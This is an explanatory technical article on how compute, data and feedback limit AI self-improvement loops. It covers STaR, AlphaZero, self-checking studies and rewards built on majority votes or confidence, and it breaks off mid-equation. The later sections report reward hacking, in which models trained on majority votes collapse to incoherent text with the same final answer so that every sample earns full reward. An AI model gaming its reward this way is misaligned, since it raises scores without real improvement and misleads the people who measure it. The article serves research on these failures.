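# Resource Limits on AI Self-Improvement Loops: How Compute, Data and Feedback Cause Stalls and Regressions

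## The parts of a self-improvement loop and what each round uses up

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the developers' software uses the scores to change the system before it produces the next batch. The evaluator can be a person, a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or the model itself. Each pass through the loop, called a round, uses up compute (processor time for running and training the model), data (the tasks and examples the model learns from) and feedback (information about which outputs were good).

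Developers use these loops largely because people are a slow and expensive source of data and feedback. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point to the cost of expert-written examples, and add that once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, it may have little left to learn from their judgements.

The idea is much older than the technique. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2001. Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argued that such a process should either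 level off or accelerate uncontrollably, and that progress at a human pace was very unlikely. In 2022, STaR (the "Self-Taught Reasoner") applied a far more modest loop to language models. Its arithmetic experiment is small enough to follow step by step.

### One round of training on sums

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach addition to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The numbers to be added had one to five digits each, and the model had to write out its working, including carries, before the final answer. At the start, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in its prompt.

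Each round begins with obtaining tasks, which uses data. The researchers drew 10,000 sums per round from a pool of 50,000 random ones. Arithmetic is unusual in that a short script can generate new sums without limit. For school word problems, they had to rely on GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems.

Next the model generates answers. One complete attempt, from the task to the final answer, is called a rollout. Rollouts use compute. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as long as sampling one.

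The scoring step supplies the feedback. A program compares each final answer with the true sum and discards every solution with a wrong answer. Each rollout yields one bit of information, which here takes almost no resources to obtain. The program doesn't check the working, but this matters little for sums because faulty working rarely gives the right total. But on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, a blind guess is right about 20% of the time, so solutions with bad reasoning can pass the check.

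The update then trains the model on the surviving solutions, which also takes compute. STaR restarts from the original GPT-J each round to avoid overfitting (learning the particular examples instead of the method). The default schedule began at 40 training steps and lengthened by 20% a round. On the word problems, it reached 7,912 steps by the thirtieth round, and Zelikman and colleagues capped it there because training was starting to take too long.

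After 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of the sums right, compared with 76.3% for GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums with answers but no working.

### How a score changes the weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, adjusting the weights so that the model gives each successive token of those examples a higher probability. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces rollouts, each receives a reward, and the update makes rollouts with higher rewards more likely.

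STaR sits on the border between these methods. Zelikman and colleagues show that fine-tuning on correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise is the expected number of correct answers,

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ],

and its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ].

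Here xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ is its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ are the model's working and answer. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a failed attempt contributes nothing. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, however much compute the attempts used.

Zelikman and colleagues found that the plain loop eventually stopped solving new training problems. In their remedy, "rationalization", they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, had the model write out working that leads to it, and then trained the model on that working with the hint removed. One round of this raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The hint is extra feedback because it gives the model the whole answer, while the score only marks an answer right or wrong.

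Many later loops generate several attempts at each task. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the model writes N queries and then G answers to each. A reward function scores the answers, and the program computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below a baseline such as the average for that query. Each update therefore requires N × G answers.

The same algorithm includes a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy. It is the average of log p(a|q) − log p_ref(a|q) over the model's own answers a to a query q. The penalty discourages large departures from the reference copy, which helps preserve the model's existing abilities but also slows changes that would raise the reward.

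Researchers monitor a loop with measures besides accuracy, such as entropy. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outputs, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. A model that splits its answers evenly between two options has an entropy of one bit, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. At zero entropy, all rollouts are identical and get the same score, so an update that relies on comparing them has no differences to learn from.

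Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Training could raise the 10% to 60% without enabling the model to solve any new problems, which would be visible only by comparing pass@k at large k before and after training. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) made that comparison for a three-billion-weight coding model trained by self-play, and concluded that the trained model was still limited by the original model's abilities.

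### Weights, judges and scaffolds

Some loops change the evaluator or the scaffold instead of the model's weights. Changing the evaluator can mean retraining a reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is) or rewriting a judge's instructions. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers along roughly these lines, with a further category for systems that carry out AI research themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) divides the scaffold more finely, into prompts, stored memories and skills, and the code that runs the agent.

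The choice of what to change affects how much a round uses up. A scaffold edit needs no training run, and people can read it and undo it, but someone still has to run the edited system on enough tasks, and score the results, to find out whether the edit helped. Changing the weights also requires a training run, and it can alter behaviour on tasks that the round never touched. Revising the evaluator requires a rarer kind of feedback: evidence about which of its past scores were wrong. Without that evidence, a rising score may have come from a better system or a more lenient evaluator.

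### Closed loops, stalls and regressions

STaR's answer key is an external check, meaning that it provides a score whose correctness does not depend on the model in training. A closed loop has no such check, and once it starts, it gets no new information from outside the model except a fixed set of unlabelled prompts (tasks without answers). Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" to mean a loop that runs without human review. A system that runs unattended against a proof checker is closed by their definition but not by the one used here, because the checker adds information in every round.

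A closed loop can only use what the model already contains. The model may still improve if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them (the generation-verification gap), or if its skill extends slightly past the examples it learned from.

Addition is a clean example of a skill that extends in this way. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a tiny model of 14 million weights on two million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits. They wrote the numbers last digit first, so that each carry goes to the next digit written. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer than before, then trained on its own unchecked answers together with the earlier data. It reached near-perfect accuracy on sums with numbers of up to 100 digits.

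The same recipe failed when numbers were written in the ordinary order. The model started with sums of up to 10 digits, and its accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Mistakes in one round's data produced more mistakes at the next length, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche". A simple filter that discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch prevented this, and accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits over 60 rounds. The filter did not require the correct answers, but it relied on people having noticed that the model's wrong answers tended to be too short.

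Lee and colleagues also planted errors in the backwards sums after round 5 and after round 20. The model tolerated errors up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy crashed, and the threshold was higher after round 20. With extra rounds of training, accuracy fell on sums that the model had answered wrongly in its own training data.

The unfiltered run is an example of regression, in which further rounds make the system worse than it was at an earlier round. Model collapse is a related decline, in which successive models lose variety and accuracy as they learn from earlier models' outputs. STaR without hints is an example of a stall, in which further rounds bring no measurable gain.

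A brittle gain is harder to spot because it looks like progress but disappears on other tasks, under another evaluator or after more training. Zelikman and colleagues produced such gains when they tried replacing hints with more random sampling. The model more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on that reasoning kept it from generalising. The choice of evaluator can also make a loop look better than it is. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology but did much less for adequacy (how fully the translation conveys the original). An evaluator that judged only style would have recorded a clear gain.

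### Why self-play in Go could keep improving

In self-play, a system trains on games or tasks that it creates by playing against itself. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, to AlphaZero. AlphaZero started from random play in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), given only the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

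Its loop has the same steps as STaR's. The tasks are positions from games between the latest network and itself, so the opponent gets stronger exactly as fast as the player. To generate a move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network's move probabilities p and by its estimate v of the final result. At the end of the game the program applies the rules and obtains the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. The update lowers the loss

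l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the estimate towards the true result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the preferences produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the compute used for search produces a training target somewhat above the player's current level. The true results correct the estimates that guide the search.

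In Go, compute supplies both the data and the feedback. AlphaZero's Go run produced 21 million games in 34 hours, and no person labelled any of them. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to play the games and 64 second-generation ones to train the networks. The two generations aren't directly comparable, but playing the games clearly took most of the hardware. AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier Go program, after eight hours. The finished version won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

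Unlike a game, a conversation has no rules that determine when it ends or who wins. *SPADE* lists sparse rewards and the open-ended environment of language among the obstacles to applying self-play there. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) distinguishes programming and mathematics, where compilers and symbolic verifiers give consistent verdicts, from work such as creative writing and forming scientific hypotheses, where evaluation is subjective and multidimensional. Published self-play research is concentrated in subjects where results can be checked. Chen and colleagues see a similar gradient across the papers they reviewed, with the strongest demonstrated improvement under formal verifiers and the weakest where a model assesses itself. Those papers differ in models, tasks and budgets, so the gradient is suggestive but can't replace a controlled comparison.

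Mathematics and code have only some of the features that make self-improvement work in Go. Winning is the whole object of Go, but software can pass its tests and still not work. A checker can verify an answer, but it doesn't supply the next problem worth attempting. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent always matches its strength, whereas a model that writes its own exercises may produce ones that are trivial or have no solution. Lee and colleagues could rank addition problems by number of digits, but they describe finding a comparable measure of difficulty for real mathematics and natural language as an open problem.

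## How much a model can gain from checking its own answers

Without an answer key like STaR's, developers often ask the model to judge its own answers and then train it on the ones it approves. This can work because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this possible advantage a precise definition. Let f be the model that generates answers, g the model that checks them, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers. For problems with one right answer, J is simply accuracy. The checker gives each answer y to a problem x a score û(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, which means throwing the rejected answers away.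 The filtered distribution of answers is then

f[w](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û(x, y)),

and the generation-verification gap is the difference in average quality between the filtered answers and the original ones:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In self-checking, f and g are the same model with different instructions.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, however well it checks. The relative gap corrects for this. It divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement on that problem, and then averages over problems:

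gap_rel(f, g) = E_x[ (J_x(f[w]) − J_x(f)) / (J_max − J_x(f)) ],

where J_x is the average quality on problem x and J_max is the highest possible quality.

The gap describes the filtered answers, and the model still has to learn from them. Call the next model f′ and suppose that training reproduces the quality of the filtered answers to within an error ε, so that J(f′) ≥ J(f[w]) − ε. Subtracting J(f) from both sides gives

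J(f′) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε.

One round therefore gains at least the gap minus the update error. It can gain more. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two models scored higher after one round than their own filtered answers because they had also learned to write the final answer in the format the test required. Comparing only the scores before and after the round would have made this look like better reasoning.

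### When filtering raises accuracy

Suppose a model is right a fraction p of the time, and the checker accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

and subtracting p gives the gap:

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Filtering helps only if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, because a − b is the only part of the formula that can be negative. If the checker approves everything, a = b and the gap is zero. Equivalently, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b.

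Suppose a model has 40% accuracy and its checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 32 right and 18 wrong ones on average, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. If the model learns from them perfectly, its own accuracy rises to 64%. Its remaining errors are likely to be subtler, since the obvious ones were the easiest to reject. If the checker now accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, it accepts an average of 57.6 right and 28.8 wrong answers out of the next 100, and accuracy among the accepted answers is only 66.7%. Checking adds less than 3 points in this round, compared with 24 in the first.

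With the original acceptance rates, the second round would have reached 82.6%, and further rounds would have approached 100%. The stall in this example comes entirely from the checker getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same condition for reinforcement learning. If q is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time as

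dq/dt = −η · (a − b)/σ · q²(1 − q)²,

where η sets the size of the updates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When a exceeds b, wrong answers die out; when b exceeds a, they take over. As long as a stays above b, errors in the reward slow learning down without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy on separate tasks rose or fell as the equation predicts.

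That optimistic result depends on a and b staying constant, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that both may drift during training. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker accepted wrong numbers within an interval around the true answer. In another, it accepted only those on one side of the true answer, an interval half as wide. The narrower interval let through fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended with a worse result because the rewards steadily pushed the model to err in that direction. Measuring a and b only before training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome.

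### What Song and colleagues measured

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of open models from Qwen, Llama and Yi. They used base models, which are pre-trained on large amounts of text but not trained to follow instructions. For each problem, a model wrote 128 answers and judged each one once. One judging method used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", another had the model reason in writing before giving a score or verdict, and a third ran a knockout tournament between answers.

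On GSM8K's school word problems, most medium and large models had gaps of between 1 and 8 percentage points. Song and colleagues concluded that small models can't improve themselves this way. They cited gaps of zero or less under nearly all methods for Llama-2 7B and the 0.5B versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, among others (the B stands for billions of weights). Their full results clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which had negative gaps in six of eight settings. Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2 0.5B had mostly positive gaps, though these stayed below one point whenever the model reasoned in writing before judging.

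When models wrote out their reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from about zero at 0.5B to 15% at 72B, with a dip at 7B. Larger models removed a larger share of their errors but had fewer to remove, so the absolute gap stayed near two points from 4B upwards. Song and colleagues also tested three families of models that had been further trained to follow instructions, and in two of them the relative gap didn't show this trend.

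When different models served as generator and checker, a stronger checker widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it. The narrowing fits the worked example's assumption that better models make errors that are harder to detect.

The gain from filtering depended as much on the task as on the model. On trivia questions, no model gained even one point, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact when answering still doesn't know it when checking. Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but a model still has to carry out the check correctly. On 4 × 4 puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and gained another 17 points from filtering, but most models gained nothing, including two Llama models with 70 billion weights.

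### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues then ran the loop repeatedly on Qwen-1.5 models of four sizes. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K, and within four on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Larger models stalled about as quickly as smaller ones. When the 7B model judged answers only by the probability of "Correct", one round eliminated nearly the whole gap.

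They attribute this to a loss of effective diversity, which they measured with pass@k. Over successive rounds, the 7B model solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. Its answers had become more consistent, and on some problems it had settled on a wrong one. Rare right answers disappeared because the model failed to recognise them as correct.

A further experiment with the 7B model supports part of this explanation. Diversity didn't fall over the rounds when true labels replaced the model's own verdicts, but it did when the 72B model was the checker. Training on its own outputs was therefore not enough to make the model lose diversity; the checker also had to approve some wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the loss of diversity stopped the gains or whether errors the checker couldn't detect caused both.

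*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with equations for a model's ability to answer and its ability to check answers. Both improve more slowly as the gap between them shrinks, and the gap may never close completely. A loop can therefore stall while the model is still somewhat better at checking than at answering.

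### Self-checking against true answers

The most direct test of self-checking is to run the same training with and without an answer key. Qi, Baby and colleagues did this at Google with logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves (*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, 2026). Each puzzle describes people who either always tell the truth (knights) or always lie (knaves), and the model must work out who is which. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. If A were lying, B would be a knight making a false statement, which is impossible. So A is a knight and B is a knave.

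The researchers used Google's Gemma 3 models. For each puzzle, a model wrote eight answers and judged each of them 16 times. An answer counted as right if the model approved it in at least 60% of those judgments and as wrong if the model rejected it in at least 60%. The researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same puzzle to make the approved answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the test puzzles had two to eight. For comparison, an "oracle" labelled the answers using the true solutions.

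In a variant called revision, the model also wrote feedback on its answer and tried again, up to four times. This takes considerably more compute. The software kept the pairs of answers in which the model had rejected one version and approved the next.

| Model | Before training | One round of self-checking | Revision | One round with the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
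| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The self-checking column shows each model's best result across four approval thresholds. A closed loop could not pick the best threshold this way, because it has no answer key. This does not affect the 4B and 12B results, since the standard 60% threshold did best for both models. For the 1B model, the standard threshold lowered accuracy to 5.6%, and only the strictest threshold produced any gain.

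Qi and colleagues also continued the 4B model's training in two ways. Three rounds of self-checking on the same puzzles brought it to 44.1%, with most of the gain in the first round. A second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people brought it to 44.8%. They compared all four self-supervised results, from 40.7% to 44.8%, with the 53.3% reached by an oracle version trained on true labels, and reported a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points. But the 53.3% comes from two stages of training, so it's a fair comparison only for the 44.8%. With equal training, the gap between self-checking and true labels is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 points after two stages. In both cases, self-checking achieved about 62% of the improvement that true labels did.

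The order of the two stages made a large difference. Self-checking on the easier puzzles followed by true labels on the harder ones reached 53.3%, the same as true labels throughout. Using true labels first and self-checking second reached at most 48.0%. On this task, at least, the model's own verdicts were an adequate substitute for an answer key on the early, easy puzzles but a poor one on the later puzzles.

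The 12B model came within a point of the oracle with revision, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This is the study's best result for self-checking, but the oracle had only one round. A second round of true labels raised the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%, so the 12B model might also have learned more from a second round. Qwen2.5-7B ended much further behind the oracle. Self-checking raised it from 17.3% to 19.4%, compared with 30.6% for the oracle.

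Most of the 4B model's improvement looks like sharpening, or moving probability onto answers that a model already favours, whether or not they are right. Over three rounds, its accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points, but its coverage, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Song and colleagues' model lost coverage. Pass@32 is a generous measure for these puzzles, because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 attempts will often include the right one by luck.

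Gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 examples built from a broad collection of reasoning problems, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, and stayed level on GSM8K. Many of the training problems, such as proofs, have no answer a program can check. Qi and colleagues suspect the model couldn't reliably tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, though they couldn't separate this from the effect of changing the training problems.

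### How capable a model has to be

Qi and colleagues suggest that self-checking requires a minimum level of ability, perhaps around 30% accuracy on these puzzles. A weak model gains little because it accepts right answers hardly more often than wrong ones. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the 4B model accepted 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones, while the 1B model accepted 32% and 30%. The samples are so small that chance could explain even the 4B model's ten-point difference, but the ranking matches the training results. Revision has a similar problem. One revision step corrected 27 of the 4B model's 100 answers and spoiled 12, while the 1B model spoiled nearly as many as it corrected.

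To gain from checking its own answers, a model needs a to exceed b by a useful margin on the task at hand. No single model size or accuracy marks the point where this happens. Qwen2.5-7B gained a little from a starting accuracy of 17%, and Qi and colleagues cite other work in which models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights improved themselves. On sudoku, some models needed more than 70 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues propose a far more demanding threshold, at which a system could simulate and modify an adequate description of itself, but this is a hypothesis, and they have no scale for measuring it.

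Qi and colleagues blame the 1B model's failure mainly on low recall: it rejected too many right answers. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of training on filtered code, points to the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones that had passed the filter lowered the success rate on unseen problems by 2.57 points. Replacing that same quarter with copies of the remaining correct solutions caused no measurable drop. The two findings are compatible. Only the ratio a/b matters in the odds formula, so a strict checker does no harm while right answers are plentiful, and the code study kept the number of training examples per problem fixed. But a 1B model rarely solves a puzzle, so rejecting two thirds of its right answers leaves it with too few.

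One round of training also made the 4B model a better checker. It then accepted 62% of right answers and only 18% of wrong ones, yet the next round added just 2.6 points, possibly because each training pair needs both an approved and a rejected answer to the same puzzle, and fewer puzzles supply both as accuracy rises. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to check itself improved its answers, but training it to answer didn't improve its self-checking. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model that learned both to answer and to check without safeguards drifted towards approving everything.

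Newer models may have less to gain from a separate check. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, using the checker only to select answers, not to train the models. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which have extra training in step-by-step reasoning, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. This seems to contradict the growth that Song and colleagues found, though they tested older models. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They attribute the small gain to reasoning models already checking their work while solving a problem. Stronger models were also more likely to approve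 their own wrong answers.

### Loops with tools or outside data

These limits apply to loops in which the model is the only source of feedback. Qi and colleagues exclude tools, other models and stronger checkers, so a stall in their experiments is not evidence that a loop with a compiler or a search engine would stall at the same point. A program that runs code can reject wrong answers that the model would accept. In the second round of the worked example, rejecting every wrong answer instead of accepting 80% of them would raise accuracy among the accepted answers from 66.7% to 100%. Search can help by supplying facts, so the near-zero gap on trivia questions is weak evidence about a model that can look up the answers.

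The oracle results show how much more the same model gains on the same puzzles when its answers are checked against the true solutions instead of by the model itself. A tool may not match that gain, because few tools are as reliable as a list of true solutions. Even with an exact check, a loop can still be limited by what the model is able to produce. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used an exact interpreter for a small language that transforms strings. The model improved with each round, but its results stayed below what the original model could reach with many attempts.

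A check can also be accurate but test the wrong thing. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K for five rounds and tested it on MATH-500, where it initially scored 45.5%. With no filter, accuracy fell to 41.4%. Keeping only solutions with correct final answers raised it to 47.2% after two rounds, but it fell to 46.2% by the fifth. When the reasoning also had to pass a set of checks, accuracy rose in every round and reached 51.2%. In the first round, these checks rejected about a third of the solutions with correct answers.

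## Training on majority votes and confidence

Developers can also train a model on rewards computed from its own outputs, without asking it to judge its answers. Their software samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that agree, or it bases the reward on how confident the model was while writing. These self-generated rewards require no answer key or second model.

### Rewards for agreement and for confidence

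The usual agreement reward is a majority vote. The model writes N answers to a problem, the software finds the most frequent final answer m, and each answer y receives

r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y is m, and 0 otherwise.

Training on majority votes assumes that a model's correct answers to a problem tend to agree with each other more than its wrong answers do. It adds little compute, because many reinforcement learning methods already sample several answers per problem. But a program has to be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

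A confidence reward uses the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens as it wrote. One version is the negative of the average entropy,

r(y) = −(1/T) Σₜ H(p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the problem, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The reward is highest when the model is nearly certain of every token. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list several alternatives, including the probability of the whole answer and "self-certainty", which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

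Neither the majority-vote reward nor the confidence reward uses the correct answer. Both depend on a correlation between the answers the model favours and the correct answers, and training can change that correlation.

### What repeated votes do to a single problem

Suppose a model gives one answer in 40% of its attempts, more often than any other. In He and colleagues' analysis, each update maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model as it stood before the update. The best possible result multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The majority answer's probability p therefore becomes

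p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the first update raises the probability of the majority answer from 0.40 to (0.40 × 2.718) / (0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60) = 0.64, the second to 0.83 and the third to 0.93. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7, whether that answer is right or wrong. Self-checking instead multiplied the odds of a right answer by a/b, which depended on how well the checker told right from wrong.

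If the 40% answer is wrong and the right one starts at 35%, the right answer falls to 21%, 10% and then 4%. The chance that it appears at least once in ten attempts drops from 99% to 34%. This is the most harmful form of sharpening, because even a better checker can't select a right answer that is missing from the model's attempts.

He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its probability, that probability converges to 1. Real updates take only a small step towards the optimum, so the figures above show the fastest possible change. The calculation also uses a reference for the KL penalty that moves with the model. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the probability would stop at 0.64. A fixed reference offers little protection in practice, because developers use much smaller penalties. With a weight of 0.001, the majority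 answer would still reach practically 100%.

He et al. trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

If training on one problem didn't affect the answers to others, a model trained on majority votes would end up as accurate as the original model's majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which a trained model's average accuracy exceeded the original model's majority vote over 64 samples. In other runs, accuracy falls far below where it started. Training on some problems must therefore be changing the answers to others.

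### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on majority votes over 32 answers per problem. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on separate competition problems. Each run's peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's. For the training sets of 12,000 MATH problems and 919 problems from past AIME contests (a US mathematics competition), majority votes worked about as well as true answers.

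The third set was DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training on true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. During the collapse, the self-generated reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. Because all its samples agreed, they all earned the full reward.

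This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same answer to every question perfectly satisfies the training objective, because the objective rewards only consistency. The MATH run also collapsed when they continued it past two passes through the data.

He et al. looked for settings that would avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every run improved and then declined. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

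The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, since a model can predict a repeated phrase very confidently. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly.

Self-certainty did worse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems at a time. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. On science questions, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The two studies used different models and data, and He and colleagues tuned each reward separately, which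 may explain why self-certainty lasted longer in their study.

He et al. call the eventual collapse inevitable, but one of their runs didn't collapse during the experiment. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning, and more than 80% of its vote-based rewards matched the true ones throughout training. The model might have collapsed later, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

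### Why more problems can make training less stable

When training on majority votes, He and colleagues found that more data made a model less robust, the opposite of its usual effect. They trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did.

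All runs had the same number of steps, so a larger set meant fewer visits to each problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, builds an explanation on this. In his simplified model, there are N problems with two possible answers each, and the log-odds of one answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The term uᵢ is specific to that problem. All problems share the term v, which represents any bias that shifts every answer the same way, such as a bias toward a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each answer.

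With three votes per problem, the average push on an answer that has probability p is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at p = 0.5, peaks at about p = 0.79, and fades as p approaches 1. If one answer starts out more likely on half the problems and the other on the rest, their pushes on v cancel out. But random sampling soon tilts v slightly towards one answer. While p is between about 0.21 and 0.79 on each problem, the tilt grows because it strengthens the pushes in its direction and weakens the opposing ones. Once p has moved outside this range in either direction, the tilt shrinks.

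Each problem's own term receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v collects the signal from all of them. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, and the tilt has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

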